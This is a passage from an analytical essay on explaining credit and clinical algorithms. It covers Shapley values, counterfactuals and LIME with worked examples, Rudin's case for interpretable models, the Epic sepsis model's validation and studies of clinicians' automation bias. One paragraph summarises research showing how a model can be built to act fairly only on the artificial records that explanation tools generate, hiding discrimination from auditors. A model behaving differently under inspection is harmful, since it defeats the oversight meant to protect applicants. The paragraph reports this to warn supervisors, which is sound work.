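The 2022 circular came close to prohibiting lenders from using opaque credit models. Its withdrawal in May 2025 reduced lenders' legal risk without making any model easier to explain, so comparing the models American lenders used before and after would be a good test of whether the circular had kept them from using opaque ones.

The commentary also gives lenders some choice about which reasons count as the principal ones. On a scorecard where more points are better, a lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average, using the average for either people who only just passed or everyone who applied. Suppose an applicant earns 10 points for income and 15 for card use. People who only just passed average 18 for income and 20 for card use, so a lender using those averages would list income first in the letter, because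 the applicant fell short by 8 points on income and 5 on card use. The averages for everyone who applied are 20 and 30, so a lender using those would list card use first, because the shortfalls are 10 points on income and 15 on card use.

### Shapley values

Subtraction works on a scorecard because each factor adds its points separately. In many machine-learning models the factors interact, so a low income may matter much more for someone who has borrowed heavily on credit cards. The lender then needs a rule for dividing the joint effect between the two factors.

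Shapley values provide such a rule, and most of the British firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey used them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them to machine learning under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score.

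In this example, a model assigns risk points, so a higher score is worse. An applicant has three adverse factors: low income (I), a poor repayment history (H) and high card use (U). The developer runs the model with every combination of these factors.

| Adverse factors present | Risk points |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| I | 20 |
| H | 14 |
| U | 24 |
| I and H | 24 |
| I and U | 46 |
| H and U | 30 |
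| I, H and U | 52 |

The applicant scores 52, which is 42 points more than the 10 an applicant with no adverse factors would score. Shapley's method divides up those 42 points by starting from 10 and adding the factors one at a time, recording how much each one raises the score. Because these amounts depend on the order, the method averages each factor's amount over every possible order.

| Order | Added by I | Added by H | Added by U |
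|---|---|---|---|
| I, H, U | 10 | 4 | 28 |
| I, U, H | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| H, I, U | 10 | 4 | 28 |
| H, U, I | 22 | 4 | 16 |
| U, I, H | 22 | 6 | 14 |
| U, H, I | 22 | 6 | 14 |
| **Average** | **16** | **5** | **21** |

High card use contributes 21 points, low income 16 and repayment history 5. In general, the contribution of factor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

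where the sum runs over every set S of factors that does not include *i*, |S| is the number of factors in that set, n is the number of factors in total, and v(S) is the score when only the factors in S are present. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the set. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly that set comes before *i*. With three factors, the weights are one third for the empty set, one sixth for each set of one and one third for the set of two. For card use, this gives 14/3 + 26/6 + 16/6 + 28/3 = 21.

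In this example, Shapley's method splits the effect of each interaction equally between the two factors involved. Low income alone adds 10 points and high card use alone adds 14, but together they add 36, so each is given 6 of the extra 12 points. History and card use have a smaller joint effect of 2 points, so each is given 1.

Shapley proved that only this division satisfies a few conditions that sound fair. The contributions add up to the whole difference, factors that always have the same effect get equal shares, a factor that never changes the score gets nothing, and if two scores are added together, each factor's contribution to the total is the sum of its contributions to the two scores. The proof doesn't establish that splitting a joint effect equally gives a refused applicant the information they need.

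The choice of reference has a larger effect. To find the score "without" high card use, the software has to substitute another level of card use. The first calculation used a person with no adverse factor. Suppose the reference applicant instead has the same high card use as the person refused, perhaps because most of the lender's customers do. The starting score is now 24, which leaves 28 points to explain. Income contributes 22 of them, history 6 and card use none.

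The main reason has changed from card use to income because the two calculations compare the applicant's score of 52 with different references, a score of 10 for a person without problems and 24 for a typical customer. Both calculations are correct. Merrick and Taly (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that developers should choose the reference deliberately and state it along with the result. Otherwise the refused applicant has no way of knowing that another reason was available.

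The amount of computation is also a problem. Three factors require eight scores, but thirty would require more than a billion. Developers therefore use approximations for most kinds of model, although fast exact methods exist for decision trees.

### Counterfactual explanations and LIME

Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores below 30, and the applicant asks what would have got her the loan. With normal card use alone, she would have scored 24 and been approved. Higher income alone would have lowered her score to 30, one point too many, and a better history alone would have lowered it to 46. Higher income and a better history together would have lowered it to 24, enough for approval even with high card use.

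This kind of answer is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post on refusals by AI, notes that the European court's hint about varying a person's data is more or less the same thing. The lender can give a counterfactual without publishing the formula, because the developer only needs to run the model on altered records.

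The example shows why a ranking of contributions cannot replace a counterfactual. The applicant's card use contributed nothing to her score relative to the typical customer, yet correcting it is the only single change that would secure the loan. If the lender names income as the main reason, she may spend a year raising it and then be refused again at 30 points.

Counterfactuals have weaknesses too. A refusal often has several, and somebody at the lender has to choose which to mention. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that a person may not be able to change one number in her record without changing others. Someone who takes a second job to raise her income may have to move house, which shortens her length of residence. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time she applies again.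 A counterfactual is most dependable when the data are wrong, because it identifies the error worth disputing.

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced another common method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The software makes many altered copies of an applicant's record, scores them with the original model, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the applicant's actual record. The simple model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

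In the example, suppose LIME used only the applicant's own record and the three copies that each correct one factor. It would give income 22 points, history 6 and card use 28. The order is the same as in the first Shapley calculation, but the amounts are different. They add up to 56, although the applicant is only 42 points above the reference, because LIME describes how steeply the score changes near this applicant and does not divide up a total. A wider selection of copies would change the numbers again.

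### Disagreement and misreading

Explanation methods often disagree on real data as well. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets, one of them German credit records. It measured whether the methods picked the same most important inputs, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each raised or lowered the prediction. The methods often differed on all three.

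They also asked data scientists what they did when two explanations conflicted. The participants had no agreed procedure. Some chose the method they considered better established, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying in lending, because an intuitive explanation is the least likely to reveal that a model relies on something strange.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain part of the disagreement in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They show that several popular methods all fit a simple model to the complex one, but use different altered records and measure the error differently. No single method does best across all such choices. On this view, many disagreements are like those in the worked example, where each method gives a correct answer to a slightly different question. A lender could therefore settle the matter by choosing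 which question to answer in its letters, but it would have to choose before seeing the reasons each method produces.

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that methods such as SHAP, whose contributions always add up to the difference between a score and a reference, can do no better than random guessing at some simple questions about sufficiently flexible models. One such question is whether a small increase in one input would raise or lower the output. A large contribution from income therefore does not guarantee that earning slightly more would help. To find out, the developer should run the model with a slightly higher income.

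A dishonest developer can also exploit these methods to hide discrimination. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered records the software generates often look unlike any real person. They built models that discriminated on real records but switched to a harmless rule when a record looked artificial, so the explanations pointed to the harmless rule. A supervisor therefore cannot accept a vendor's explanations as proof that a model is fair, although the paper does not show that any lender has built such a model.

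Even a correct explanation can mislead the people who work with it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use two tools on a dataset in which the researchers had planted common faults, and then surveyed 197 more. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed a generalised additive model, which is interpretable in itself because it adds up a separate curve for each input. Many participants trusted the tools too much, and few could describe accurately what the charts showed. Some took a polished chart as a sign that the model was ready for use. The participants build models for a living, so a loan officer with less training and less time is unlikely to do better.

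### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders, courts and hospitals should avoid most of these difficulties by using models that need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the original model, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

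Rudin also denies that interpretability usually requires giving up accuracy, at least where the data consist of meaningful, well-organised inputs. Part of her argument is that many different models often predict about equally well on the same data, in which case some of them are likely to be simple. She cites a list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative is to require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable models were.

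The scores in the worked example illustrate the appeal of her position. All eight fit on a card with six lines:

| Line on the card | Points |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 |
| Low income | 10 |
| Poor repayment history | 4 |
| High card use | 14 |
| Low income together with high card use | 12 |
| Poor history together with high card use | 2 |

Anyone can add up the refused applicant's points to get 52, and cross out lines to see what would have brought her below 30. The joint effect of income and card use, which Shapley's method divided between two factors, has its own line. The lender still has to choose a reference to decide which line to name first, but an interpretable model makes that choice visible, and the applicant could check the lender's answer if she had the scorecard.

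In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which teams had to build a black-box model from the records of about 10,000 home-equity borrowers and then explain it. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and Joanna Radin recount how Rudin's team found that an interpretable model was about as accurate as a black box, and submitted that instead. One dataset chosen for a competition proves little about lending in general, and the people reporting the result had a stake in it.

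Broader comparisons give partial support. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It used 20 tabular datasets, which have rows and named columns, like most credit records. Older types of interpretable model tend to do worse, though. *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) tested 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found that combinations of many models beat logistic regression, the traditional basis for scorecards.

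Black boxes have also kept improving. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) found that large collections of decision trees outperformed neural networks on medium-sized tables. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) then presented a neural network that beat the tree methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. An interpretable model that matched the best black box in 2019 may not match today's best. A difference that looks negligible in an academic comparison can still be worth a lot of money to a bank with a million borrowers.

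Some critics question whether simple models are as readable as their supporters assume. Zachary Lipton observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that a linear model with very many inputs may be no easier to follow than a compact neural network. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings predicted its output better. But they were no more inclined to follow it when doing so would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied misread both the additive model and SHAP.

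*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that a post-hoc explanation can improve people's working knowledge of a system even if it does not reproduce the system's reasoning. For example, SHAP might show a developer that a credit model relies heavily on the time of day when people apply, which is useful to know even if the exact numbers are debatable. This defence is much stronger for developers, who can run more tests, than for applicants, who get one letter and cannot run the model again.

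Rudin's argument also applies less well to inputs such as free text, whose individual columns have no obvious meaning. It does nothing about secrecy, which is the main barrier for COMPAS. Rudin recognises that companies profit from keeping models proprietary, which may explain the popularity of black boxes better than their accuracy does.

For ordinary loan applications, with a few dozen named inputs, her milder proposal seems hard to reject. Fitting an additive model to data that a lender has already prepared takes little work. If the additive model is nearly as accurate as the black box, the lender can use it and avoid defending an approximation. If it is much less accurate, the lender can show its supervisor evidence that the black box is worth the trouble.

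### What the developer can compute, the lender must say and the applicant can use

In the example, the model's developer can compute all eight scores, the contributions measured against any reference, and every correction that would bring the applicant below 30. A lender that bought the model may receive only the number 52 and a short list of factors, so before it refuses anyone, it needs a contract that lets it submit altered records for scoring.

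An American lender that refuses credit has to send the applicant the principal factors, perhaps "card use" and "income". It does not have to tell her which of them would have changed the outcome, or whom it compared her with. Under the EU's GDPR, the lender, or the firm that produced the score, has to explain how her data led to the result if she asks. Since 20 November 2026, European borrowers have had a further right under the revised Consumer Credit Directive. According to SmarterArticles, they can ask for a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment, a person's involvement and a review of the decision. This right applies even if only part of the assessment is automated, whereas the GDPR right requires a fully automated decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) suggests reading the directive's duty to explain in light of the GDPR, because the wording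 is so similar. The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.

Data protection authorities have begun to fine lenders that don't adequately explain credit refusals. Berlin's authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in May 2023. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, the bank's automated process had refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit history and a high income, who then asked for the reasons. In September 2025 Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025) reports that the company had refused card applicants despite their good creditworthiness, and datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* adds that it answered their questions with boilerplate. Both companies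 were using their systems before they could, or would, explain the results. This suggests that lenders don't always wait until they can explain a system before using it, and that poor explanations can cost them money after deployment.

More detail would not necessarily have helped the people who complained. Data Protection Report describes FCA research in which people given more information about how a credit algorithm works showed worse judgement on average. Having a language model turn the numbers into friendlier prose might make a letter easier to read, but it adds another step where the explanation can become unfaithful.

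An applicant can do roughly two things with a good explanation. She can correct a mistake in her data, but she needs to see the data to do that, access that Colorado will soon require. Or she can change her circumstances and apply again, in which case a counterfactual is more useful than a list of factors. Neither helps much if the data are right and she thinks the lender's rule is unfair. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats Edwards and Veale's 2017 point that an accurate account of what drove a score is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest, correct or object. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) goes further and argues that companies should not treat such explanations alone as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR.

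To contest a rule, the applicant needs someone at the lender who can examine her case, understands the score, and has the authority to overturn the result. An employee who sees only the vendor's number and the same two factors as the applicant can check whether her card use was recorded correctly, but not whether it was a good enough reason to refuse her the loan.

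## Hospital alerts and scans: whether explanations help clinicians

Nurses and doctors also act on scores from software their hospitals buy, usually with less time than a loan officer has. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in hospital has it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell early on whether a patient has sepsis.

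Epic Systems included a sepsis model in its electronic health record software. The first version appeared in 2018 and rescored each patient every 15 minutes. A score above a threshold chosen by the hospital triggered an alert. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model before researchers published what they described as its first independent validation.

### An outside test of the Epic sepsis model

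*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults during 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, from December 2018 to October 2019.

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's own documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the figure at Michigan was 0.63.

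A nurse cannot tell from the AUC what to expect from an alert, because that depends on the threshold. Michigan set the threshold at a score of 6, within the range Epic suggested. The following counts come from the published totals.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

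The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, so random alerts at the same rate would have caught about 18% of cases. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff therefore had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

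An alert is most useful when it identifies a patient whom doctors have overlooked. Only 183 of the patients the alerts caught had not received antibiotics in time, or about one such patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Epic replied that Michigan had not tuned the model properly. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said the low threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases of sepsis, and it could not have raised the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

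Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use.

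Timing matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score goes up, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already thought. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital system. The model looked accurate when the researchers counted predictions made after tests or treatment for sepsis, but its earlier predictions were no better than chance.

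### What the hospitals could see

Epic disputed the many accounts that present its model as a black box. It told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the full formula and inputs on their own systems, and that customers could find accuracy figures and information about training on its website. Patients and the public did not have this access. The first version of the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a credit scorecard does. If Epic's account is right, a hospital's analysts could have noticed the antibiotic orders among the inputs and asked whether the model's predictions merely reflected what doctors already suspected.

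They could not have learned from the formula how well the score worked on their own patients. The Michigan researchers needed ten months of records, their own definition of sepsis and the statistical skill to do the comparison to find that out. An editorial published with the study urged health systems to support data scientists for such work. A small hospital without a data scientist would have had to rely on the vendor's figures, even if it could read the formula.

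Hospitals adopted the model despite the lack of independent evidence, and by 2021, 170 of Epic's customers were using it. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, the model sent so many alerts after adoption that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned it off. In this case, poor transparency probably helped a weak product spread, and its poor performance later reduced its use.

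### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company began the work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. The new model uses gradient boosting, a tree-based method. Epic also adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust the model using data from their own past patients.

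*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, roughly double the old rates. The new version still uses medication records, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes, but its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

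Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses. The model cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour without one. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the alerts save lives.

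The newer model is harder to interpret than the old formula, but it performs better. Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the local training at once, so the comparison cannot show which change helped most. Still, a hospital that chose the version that was easier to interpret would have chosen the one that performed worse. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

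### Image explanations and biased models

A hospital that has tested its model still has to decide what to show clinicians beside each output. Many developers of imaging software add a picture highlighting the parts of the scan that most influenced the model. In theory, a doctor who sees the wrong area highlighted will disregard the model's output.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised experiment published in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

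The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, and 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. They then assessed six more with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations as well and 231 to see none.

| Change from unaided accuracy, in percentage points | Without explanations | With explanations |
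|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This result is compatible with explanations slightly increasing the harm or preventing more than half of it, so it is not a good reason to rely on them as a safeguard.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations were faithful in this respect, but clinicians still followed the models too often.

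The table also gives a rough estimate of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Suppose a model is biased for some of a ward's patients and works normally for the rest. Without explanations, it would lower the clinicians' average accuracy if it were biased for more than about one patient in five. With explanations, that limit would rise to about one in three. That difference is too uncertain to plan around, but a hospital gains more by finding the bias before turning the model on than by adding explanations.

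These were written cases, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. A doctor on a ward could re-examine the patient or ask a colleague, but would also have other patients waiting.

### Automation bias

The clinicians' response to the biased models is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement of it. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

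| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice presented as coming from AI, but not how often a real product would mislead them.

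Even physicians trained in AI can be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the trial. The physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced. One group received answers without errors. The other group, for whom the researchers had inserted serious mistakes into some answers, scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. A newsletter by Patel puts the gap at 14 percentage points.

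A language model can also explain its reasons in prose, which a doctor may find easier to follow than a coloured X-ray. There is little evidence so far that this helps doctors catch errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered alone, then after seeing the model's answer, and again after seeing its reasoning. Biased answers held back or worsened their diagnoses, and seeing the reasoning did not undo the effect. However, the estimates are extremely imprecise, with one confidence interval running from about 6 to nearly 6,000.

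*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside medicine. People relied on a model's predictions more when they came with explanations, but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and people's accuracy hardly changed. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs replication, but it suggests how an explanation can increase trust without improving decisions.

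Clinicians' confidence is an equally unreliable guide. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 experiment, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested it and 40.0% of the time when it did not. They tended to feel more confident when using the system, whether or not its suggestion was right.

### When explanations do help

Other studies are more encouraging. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Several linked explanations to better decisions as well as better opinions of the software, but Ud Din and colleagues call the research "methodologically fragile". They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, because a few people's opinions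 could determine its result.

The kind of explanation may matter more than whether there is one. Attribution methods, such as the highlighted X-rays in Jabbour's experiment, mostly improved clinicians' opinions of the software, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Better decisions were more often associated with example-based explanations, which show similar past cases, and concept-based ones, which name a recognisable medical feature. A radiologist has more to check when she can compare a past tumour with the one on the screen than when she is shown a red patch over the lung.

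This fits a broader finding that people defer to software more when they find its output harder to verify. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the answer easier than accepting it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. Relevant explanations and signals of the model's confidence contributed to this. Three of those 11 studies still reported over-reliance or related biases, especially when clinicians found explanations very reassuring or were short of time.

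Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a model that is right. In some controlled studies of second opinions from AI, this was the more common error. To judge an explanation, a hospital therefore has to count how often doctors accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, rather than whether they become more trusting or more sceptical. Many studies of trust do not measure this.

### Validation or explanation

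Two years before Jabbour's experiment, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that explanations could not protect individual patients. Highlighting shows which area of a scan influenced a model's output, but not which feature in that area mattered. If the highlighted area covers the heart, a doctor may assume from intuition that the model detected an enlarged heart, when it may have responded to something else in the same place.

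They also point out that explanation methods can themselves fail, so a doctor has to judge the explanation as well as the prediction. They conclude that developers and hospitals should rely on thorough validation, both where a model was developed and elsewhere. Testing a model on thousands of patients shows directly whether it works. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises a related 2021 criticism by Babic and colleagues that reasons produced after the fact give people a false impression of understanding, or "ersatz understanding".

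Critics of explanation often compare AI to medicines. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they work. On this view, patients would lose out if hospitals chose a less accurate model merely because they could understand it.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals should always validate a model and can then decide separately whether it also needs explanations. They also find the comparison with drugs misleading. Medicine requires specialists to operate X-ray machines because somebody has to recognise when a complex device goes wrong.

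They accept the objection about highlighted images but think it applies much less to health records, because a blood glucose level, unlike a single pixel, means something by itself. If a model's explanation names glucose and body mass index, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible grounds for predicting a complication.

Explanations can help developers find errors before a trial starts. A developer who discovers that a model relies on something clinically implausible can discard the model without spending years and a lot of money testing it. Later, doctors can report odd explanations the model gives for individual patients, and the hospital can look for a pattern. Validation could miss such a fault if the test data came from the same hospital as the training data and had the same quirks.

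Jabbour's results suggest that this work should not depend on individual doctors at the bedside. An auditor who reviews 200 explanations and finds that they highlight bones in every patient over 80 has a much easier task than a doctor with one X-ray. Ghassemi seems to agree about auditing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk she gave, concludes that explanations can and should help people monitor systems for flaws and biases. The main remaining dispute is whether clinicians should see an explanation with every output.

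The case for showing explanations is stronger when somebody wants to contest a decision. A validation study measures how often a model is right, but not whether it is right about a particular patient. Cinà and colleagues describe a doctor who distrusts a prediction because the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, which gives the doctor something specific to raise with colleagues. This only works if the explanation is faithful to the model, and none of the experiments above tested whether explanations help patients or doctors contest decisions more successfully.

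Explanations may also help people learn. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that clinicians who see many of them could learn where a model is dependable. Researchers might find a pattern that suggests a new hypothesis about a disease. But *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake correlations for causes. In the Epic model, antibiotic orders were associated with a high risk of sepsis. Nobody would conclude that antibiotics cause sepsis, but the same mistake would be much easier to make with a less familiar input.

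On the evidence so far, Ghassemi and colleagues are right that a hospital should validate a model first. The Michigan study exposed the weakness of a model whose formula customers could reportedly read, and explanations did not protect the clinicians in Jabbour's study from models that a proper test would have rejected. The replies are convincing about the limits of validation, particularly that it does not show why a model fails.

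### What staff and patients in Geneva asked for

*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a 2024 review of the ethical arguments, found that some writers thought the need for explanation depends on the stakes and on how much the system does by itself. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, put a similar question to people at Geneva University Hospitals. They chose 31 of 44 volunteers: 11 health professionals, four software developers, seven other staff and researchers, six patients, carers and parents, and three medical students. Four more people joined later. Between 20 and 29 people attended each one-hour workshop.

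At the start, 13 of 29 respondents had never heard of AI transparency, although 25 considered it important. In the second workshop, participants sorted possible requirements by importance. The ability to request human review of an automated decision came first, with 84% calling it essential. An explanation of the factors behind an output, documentation of training data and a statement of the model's confidence each got 68%. Only 24% considered a general description of how the model works essential.

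Participants then rated the minimum transparency they would need to accept AI in each of five uses, on a scale from 1 to 10. They rated 18 requirements separately, and the table shows the averages from the second round.

| Use of AI | Minimum transparency required |
|---|---|
| Chatbot informing patients | 6.54 |
| Tool summarising documents for clinicians | 7.18 |
| Deciding who is seen first | 7.44 |
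| Proposing a diagnosis | 7.68 |
| Recommending treatment | 7.71 |

The average requirement rose as AI intervened more deeply in care, though by only 0.03 points from diagnosis to treatment. Some individual requirements did not follow this pattern. Participants wanted human review most for deciding who is seen first (9.0) and less for treatment (8.2). They also saw the greatest risk in deciding who is seen first, perhaps because a patient the software wrongly sends to the back of the queue may not see a doctor in time to correct the error. Answers usually had a standard deviation of two to four points, so these small differences are weak evidence about people other than the participants.

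Before the second round, participants were briefed for up to 20 minutes on black boxes, post-hoc explanations, interpretable models and the limits of each. The briefing made no detectable difference to what they asked for, and the average for each use changed by no more than 0.25 points. Bjelogrlic and colleagues infer that the demand for transparency comes more from the clinical stakes and the wish for human oversight than from unfamiliarity with the technology. A longer course might have had more effect.

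The requirement for concrete examples of what a system can do and its limits changed most, rising 0.64 points. Requests for reports on performance and bias rose by 0.44. Both increases would fit a group that had just learned not to expect too much from explanations, but with 27 people and such varied answers, they could easily be due to chance.

The study bears directly on adoption because it asked what people would need before accepting a tool, but it did not observe anyone accepting or refusing one. The participants volunteered several lunch breaks to discuss AI, so they may care more about transparency than their colleagues do. Some of their demands also proved difficult to meet in practice. When the researchers proposed solutions, participants rejected a proposal to record AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan, and they doubted that hospitals could guarantee access to a human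 contact in the highest-stakes uses.

Human review, their first priority, has a more serious problem because the reviewer would be a clinician looking at a model's output, and experiments on automation bias show that clinicians in that position often approve wrong answers. Interfaces that make people think a case through before they can accept the software's suggestion can reduce over-reliance, but users find them harder to work with, and a hospital would have to give its reviewers enough time to use them.

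## Model cards in US hospital software: a disclosure rule made and withdrawn

Most participants in the Geneva workshops considered documentation of a system's training data essential. Since January 2025, US federal rules have required suppliers of hospital record software to provide it. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, largely because the government found no sign that anyone was using the documents.

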